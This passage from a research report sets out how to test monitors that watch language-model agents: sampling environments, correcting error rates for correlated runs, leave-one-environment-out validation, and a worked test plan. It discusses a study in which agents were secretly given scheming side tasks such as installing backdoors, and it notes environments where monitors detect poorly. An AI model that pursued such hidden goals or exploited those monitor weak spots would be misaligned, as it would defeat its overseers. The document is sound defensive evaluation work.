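The test data should represent the setting where the monitor will be used. Riley and colleagues give the example of UK Biobank, a medical database that enrolled only people aged 40 to 69, so testing a model on it leaves the model's accuracy for everyone else uncertain. Similarly, testing a monitor on banking and email tasks leaves its accuracy on coding agents uncertain. Riley and colleagues also recommend stating whether a test assesses reproducibility (performance in a setting like the original one) or transportability (performance in a deliberately different one).

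If the company has a list of its environments, the testers can draw a random sample from it and use ordinary statistics to generalise to the whole list. Without a list, they can only choose environments that differ in stated ways, and make that choice before seeing any scores. Conclusions about other environments then rest on judgement.

Some loss of performance on new data is normal. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that AUCs often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on patients from outside the development data. Only a third of the studies it covered had tested their models on such patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) object to calling any model "validated", because performance varies between places and over time. They also suspect that researchers mostly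 publish favourable external tests. Whoever commissions a study can reduce the risk of selective publication by having someone other than the developer run it and agreeing beforehand to publish the result.

### How many runs the error rates need

As calculated earlier, a test needs 299 normal runs without a false alarm to bring the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

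Planning for zero false alarms is risky, though, because good monitors often fail such a test. A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a false alarm, and one with a true rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A larger test of 913 runs can allow up to four false alarms and still keep the limit below 1%, and a monitor with a true rate of 0.1% passes it 99.7% of the time.

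A common rule of thumb in medicine is to estimate the AUC from at least 100 cases with the outcome and 100 without. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, accept this as a starting point but prefer to choose the width of the confidence interval first and calculate the sample size from it. For monitors, 100 runs per class is far too few, because an AUC of 0.95 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.92 to 0.98. Under the equal-variance model, that interval corresponds to detection rates from 36% to 73% at a 1% false alarm rate.

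### Why 300 runs can be worth 19

All these numbers assume independent runs, but false alarms tend to cluster in particular environments, where runs share tools, document formats and task types. If each environment supplies m runs and the correlation between two runs from the same environment is ρ, the effective number of independent runs is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 300 runs come from ten environments, 30 from each, and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 15.5, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. If the monitor raises no false alarms, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate is then roughly 14% instead of 1%. A correlation of 0.5 is high but possible. A monitor that raises false alarms on half of the runs in one of the ten environments, and on none in the others, has a correlation of about 0.47.

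More runs from the same ten environments hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed the number of environments divided by ρ, and that limit is 20 here. Spreading the same 300 runs over 100 environments would raise n_eff to 150.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on language-model benchmarks, using a standard error that accounts for clusters of related questions. On DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it was 1.88 times the naive one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. The Python library *evalci* (2026) now automates such calculations. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. For monitors, the equivalent is to report the number of environments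 next to the number of runs.

Estimating ρ requires comparing environments, so a test with only one environment cannot estimate it. A cruder approach avoids ρ by counting each environment as one pass or failure. The table gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of environments where the monitor fails, assuming the testers drew the environments at random and the monitor passed in all of them.

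| Environments tested, all passed | Upper limit on share that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

So a success in one environment, however many runs it included, is compatible with failure in almost all the others.

### Leaving out one environment at a time

Before the final test, developers can learn a good deal about variation between environments by building the monitor on all but one of their development environments and scoring it on the one left out. They repeat this until each environment has been left out once. They also need to set the threshold without using the left-out environment, or the false alarm rate will look lower than it is. The only difference from nested cross-validation with random folds is that each environment is kept whole.

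Collins and colleagues call the medical version internal-external cross-validation. Their example is a model that predicts whether hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, built from the records of 74,944 people in nine UK regions. When its developers left out each region in turn and tested the model on it, the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. That is good evidence that the model would have performed similarly in another UK region at the time, and weaker evidence that it would do so in a different health system.

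The results for individual environments matter as much as the average. If a monitor has AUCs of 0.99 in nine environments and 0.55 in the tenth, the average of 0.95 hides the environment that developers most need to investigate.

Researchers can compute a confidence interval for the average by bootstrapping whole environments, keeping all the runs from each one they draw. Resampling individual runs would treat the environments as fixed and leave out the variation between them. To compare a monitor with a baseline, researchers should recalculate the difference between them in every resample, since both score the same runs.

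Even this interval is too narrow when there are few environments. For an average over five environments, it is about 37% narrower than the standard t interval, compared with 6% for thirty. Like any bootstrap interval, it also shrinks to a single point after a perfect result, and the pass-or-fail table is then a better guide.

### Black-box monitors tuned on 2,000 synthetic transcripts

Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, clearly separated building their monitors from testing them. The monitors are prompted language models that read an agent's tool calls and outputs, but not its private reasoning, and give each run a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They are meant to detect scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal its developers would reject while appearing to cooperate.

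The researchers developed the monitors using 2,000 synthetic transcripts, half of which contained scheming. A language model wrote 1,000 of the transcripts in full, including the tool outputs. For the other 1,000, one model played the agent and another simulated its tools. They compared 15 prompts on each of three language models and picked the best combination using only this synthetic data.

The test used 7,500 runs from five environments in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out tasks with working tools. In half of the runs, the agent also had a hidden side task, such as installing a backdoor or forwarding confidential emails. A program checked whether the agent had completed the side task, so the labels did not depend on another language model.

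Storf and colleagues report a partial AUC, the average detection rate over false alarm rates from 0% to 20%. Guessing scores 0.1 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitors chosen on the two synthetic datasets scored 0.866 and 0.853. An appendix recommends three prompts, all paired with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.863 to 0.895. The paper identifies the prompt that scored 0.895 as the best on the test data, so selection may have inflated that figure very slightly.

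This is good evidence that a monitor built without any real examples can work on agents that use real tools. Further tuning on the synthetic data, by hand or with automated prompt optimisers, usually didn't improve results on the test runs and sometimes made them worse. A monitor tuned on 1,000 other runs from the test environments reached only 0.81, so the difference between synthetic and real transcripts can't be the only obstacle. However, that comparison used less tuning and covered only some of the five environments.

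The environments differed far more than the pooled figures suggest. In a smaller experiment with the open model Kimi K2.6 as the monitor, the best of the 15 prompts had these partial AUCs:

| Environment | Partial AUC |
|---|---|
| BashBench (command-line tasks) | 0.993 |
| AgentDojo (office and banking tools) | 0.990 |
| Infrastructure-as-Code (cloud configuration) | 0.937 |
| SHADE-Arena (long office workflows) | 0.784 |
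| RogueEval (code that runs or evaluates the agent) | 0.749 |

The paper's 95% interval for the pooled result is 0.897 to 0.917. Treating the five environments as a random sample gives an average of 0.89, with an interval from about 0.75 to 1. The corresponding range for the result in one new environment is about 0.54 to 1. These figures are rough because there are only five values and the measure can't exceed 1. The experiment also left out transcripts longer than 24,000 tokens, including 45% of those from SHADE-Arena, which were probably among the hardest.

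Three other choices limit what the study supports. The researchers excluded about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent hadn't completed the side task, and a program can't tell a failed attempt from no attempt. So the results don't cover failed attempts, which a developer would also want to catch. The agents received their hidden goals as instructions, and an agent that developed such a goal on its own might behave differently. Partial AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a threshold set on synthetic transcripts would give the same false alarm rate on real ones.

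### What to record for each environment

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) proposes a standard set of fields for reporting tests of anomaly detectors. The framework is for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the paper demonstrates it on a simulated lunar lander with eight detectors and nine types of anomaly. Each combination of detector and anomaly has its own row, which lists several versions of the AUC, the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate, the F1 score, the delay before the first alarm, and how well the alarms match the period of the anomaly.

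The study should also report how many normal and anomalous runs it used, how long they were, when the anomaly began, and how it calculated each interval. It should list the detector's settings, the random seeds, and the versions of the environment, agent and software. For a monitor of language-model agents, it makes sense to add a separate row for each environment and to state the threshold and where it came from.

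A score that naturally rises during an episode can look like a detector if the anomalies always start partway through. In the lander test, they always began a third of the way through. When Mittag and colleagues compared steps before and after the anomaly began, one of the eight scores had an average AUC of 0.901. The same comparison of early and late steps gave 0.812 on episodes with no anomaly. When they compared anomalous steps with normal steps at the same point in the episode, the AUC fell to 0.539. Hijacked agents also tend to misbehave after some ordinary work, so testers should compare step 20 of a hijacked run with step 20 of a normal one.

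Measuring the delay can reveal a monitor that ranks well but warns too late. The detector with the highest average AUC under the stricter comparison (0.874) took an average of 272 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise its first alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on a set of normal data, and many anomalous scores stayed below that threshold until late in the episode.

### What synthetic anomalies can stand in for

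Estimating the false alarm rate requires only normal runs, which are usually plentiful. Real anomalies are scarce, and a handful of them gives only an imprecise estimate of the detection rate. If a monitor catches all of five real incidents, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its detection rate is 55%. If it catches all of twenty, the limit is 86%. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that somebody noticed.

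Researchers therefore have to produce most anomalies on purpose. Mittag and colleagues edit a finished recording only when the anomaly affects just the recording, as with a noisy sensor. They introduce a fault during the run if it would change what the agent does next, as a stuck engine would. Pasting a malicious tool call into a finished transcript is likewise a poor substitute for hijacking an agent, because the later steps would not show the agent continuing its new task. If another model wrote the pasted step, the activations would also differ from those of a hijacked agent.

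Deliberate anomalies can show whether a monitor detects a given kind of behaviour at a given strength, and whether it still does so in new environments. Testers should vary the strength, because in the lander test one detector's AUC on one fault rose from 0.608 to 0.927 as the fault grew. Deliberate anomalies can't show how common each kind is in practice, so an average detection rate depends on the mixture the testers chose. Reporting a rate for each kind lets readers weight the rates by the mixture they expect. The few real incidents are most useful as a final check on whether they score about as high as the deliberate anomalies.

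### A worked plan for a monitor with d = 4

A hypothetical monitor reads the activations of an office agent. It separates 30 normal runs from 30 hijacked runs, all from one email environment, with an effect size (d) of 4. Under the equal-variance model, it would detect 95% of hijacked runs at a 1% false alarm rate. The 95% interval for d runs from 3.1 to 4.9, which corresponds to detection rates between 79% and 99%. These estimates apply only to that email environment.

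A company that runs the same agent in 200 office environments wants to use the monitor in all of them. It makes the same claim as before, that the monitor achieves at least 80% detection and at most 2% false alarms on average, and adds that the monitor fails badly in fewer than 10% of environments.

The developers draw ten environments at random and collect 200 normal and 40 hijacked runs in each. To see whether the monitor is worth a full test, they fit it on nine environments and measure its AUC on the tenth, leaving out each environment in turn. If the AUC ranges from 0.6 to 0.99 across the omitted environments, they can stop and avoid most of the work of a full test. Otherwise, they fit the final monitor on half of the normal runs, use the other 1,000 to set a threshold for 1% false alarms, and then freeze both the monitor and the threshold.

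An independent team draws 30 of the remaining environments and collects 100 normal and 20 hijacked runs in each, 3,600 in total. The normal runs include some in which the agent sees an attack and ignores it. The team decides in advance how to treat crashed runs, and a bad failure means more than five false alarms among the 100 normal runs or fewer than 12 detections among the 20 hijacked ones. It commits to this rule before scoring anything:

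- **The claim stands** if the one-sided 95% limits, from resampling environments, are at most 2% for false alarms and at least 80% for detection, and no environment shows a bad failure.
- **The threshold needs work** if the claim fails only because of false alarms and the AUC is at least 0.95 in every environment. The developers may then add a local calibration step, which needs a new test in new environments.
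- **The claim fails** in every other case. The 30 environments become development data, and the next version needs fresh ones.

A monitor with 1% false alarms and 95% detection everywhere would avoid a bad failure in all 30 environments about 98% of the time, compared with only 4% for a monitor with a 10% chance of a bad failure in each. The rule is less reliable at screening out monitors between these two, since one with a 5% chance of a bad failure in each environment would still avoid any 21% of the time.

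The 3,000 normal runs would support a false alarm rate below 0.1% if they were independent and none raised an alarm. With a within-environment correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 59 independent runs, which would only support a rate below about 5%. The company would then need more environments to support even its 2% claim.

Environments are probably also the main expense, because someone has to build the tools, write the tasks and check the labels. If an environment costs as much to set up as c runs cost to collect, the number of runs per environment that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is

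m = √( c(1 − ρ)/ρ ).

With c = 400, this gives 60 runs per environment for a correlation of 0.1 and 20 for a correlation of 0.5. The plan uses more runs so that each environment can also be judged separately. A company that can afford only ten test environments can still run the study, but it should claim less, because finding no failures in ten environments would not rule out failure in up to 26% of environments.

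Existing logs are cheaper than new runs. Riley and colleagues accept existing data for testing medical models if the data record what the model needs and match the intended setting. Logs of ordinary agent runs could supply many of the normal cases if they include whatever the monitor reads and someone checks a sample for undetected anomalies. Few companies are likely to store activations routinely, so testing a probe would usually require new runs.

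### Which claim each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High AUC on the data used to build the monitor | None about new runs |
| Held-out runs or nested cross-validation in one environment | The monitor ranks new runs of the same tasks there |
| Held-out tasks in one environment | It ranks runs of new tasks there |
| Leaving out each development environment in turn | This way of building monitors tends to transfer between such environments |
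| Frozen monitor and threshold in many randomly drawn new environments | Stated error rates, within intervals, for that population of environments and that agent |
| The same test on agents built on several new models | The error rates carry over to similar models |
| Attack by an adaptive adversary with stated knowledge and budget | An upper bound on the worst-case detection rate against adversaries at least that capable |
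| Regular labelled samples from actual use | The error rates still hold for current traffic, as far as the samples include anomalies |

Passing the test in one row doesn't always mean a monitor will pass the others. A monitor can pass in 30 environments and still fail against the first adaptive attack, or it can resist an attack in one environment and raise constant false alarms in the next. A developer worried only about accidental failures may reasonably spend the whole budget on more environments, while one worried about hijacking or sabotage also needs the adversarial test.
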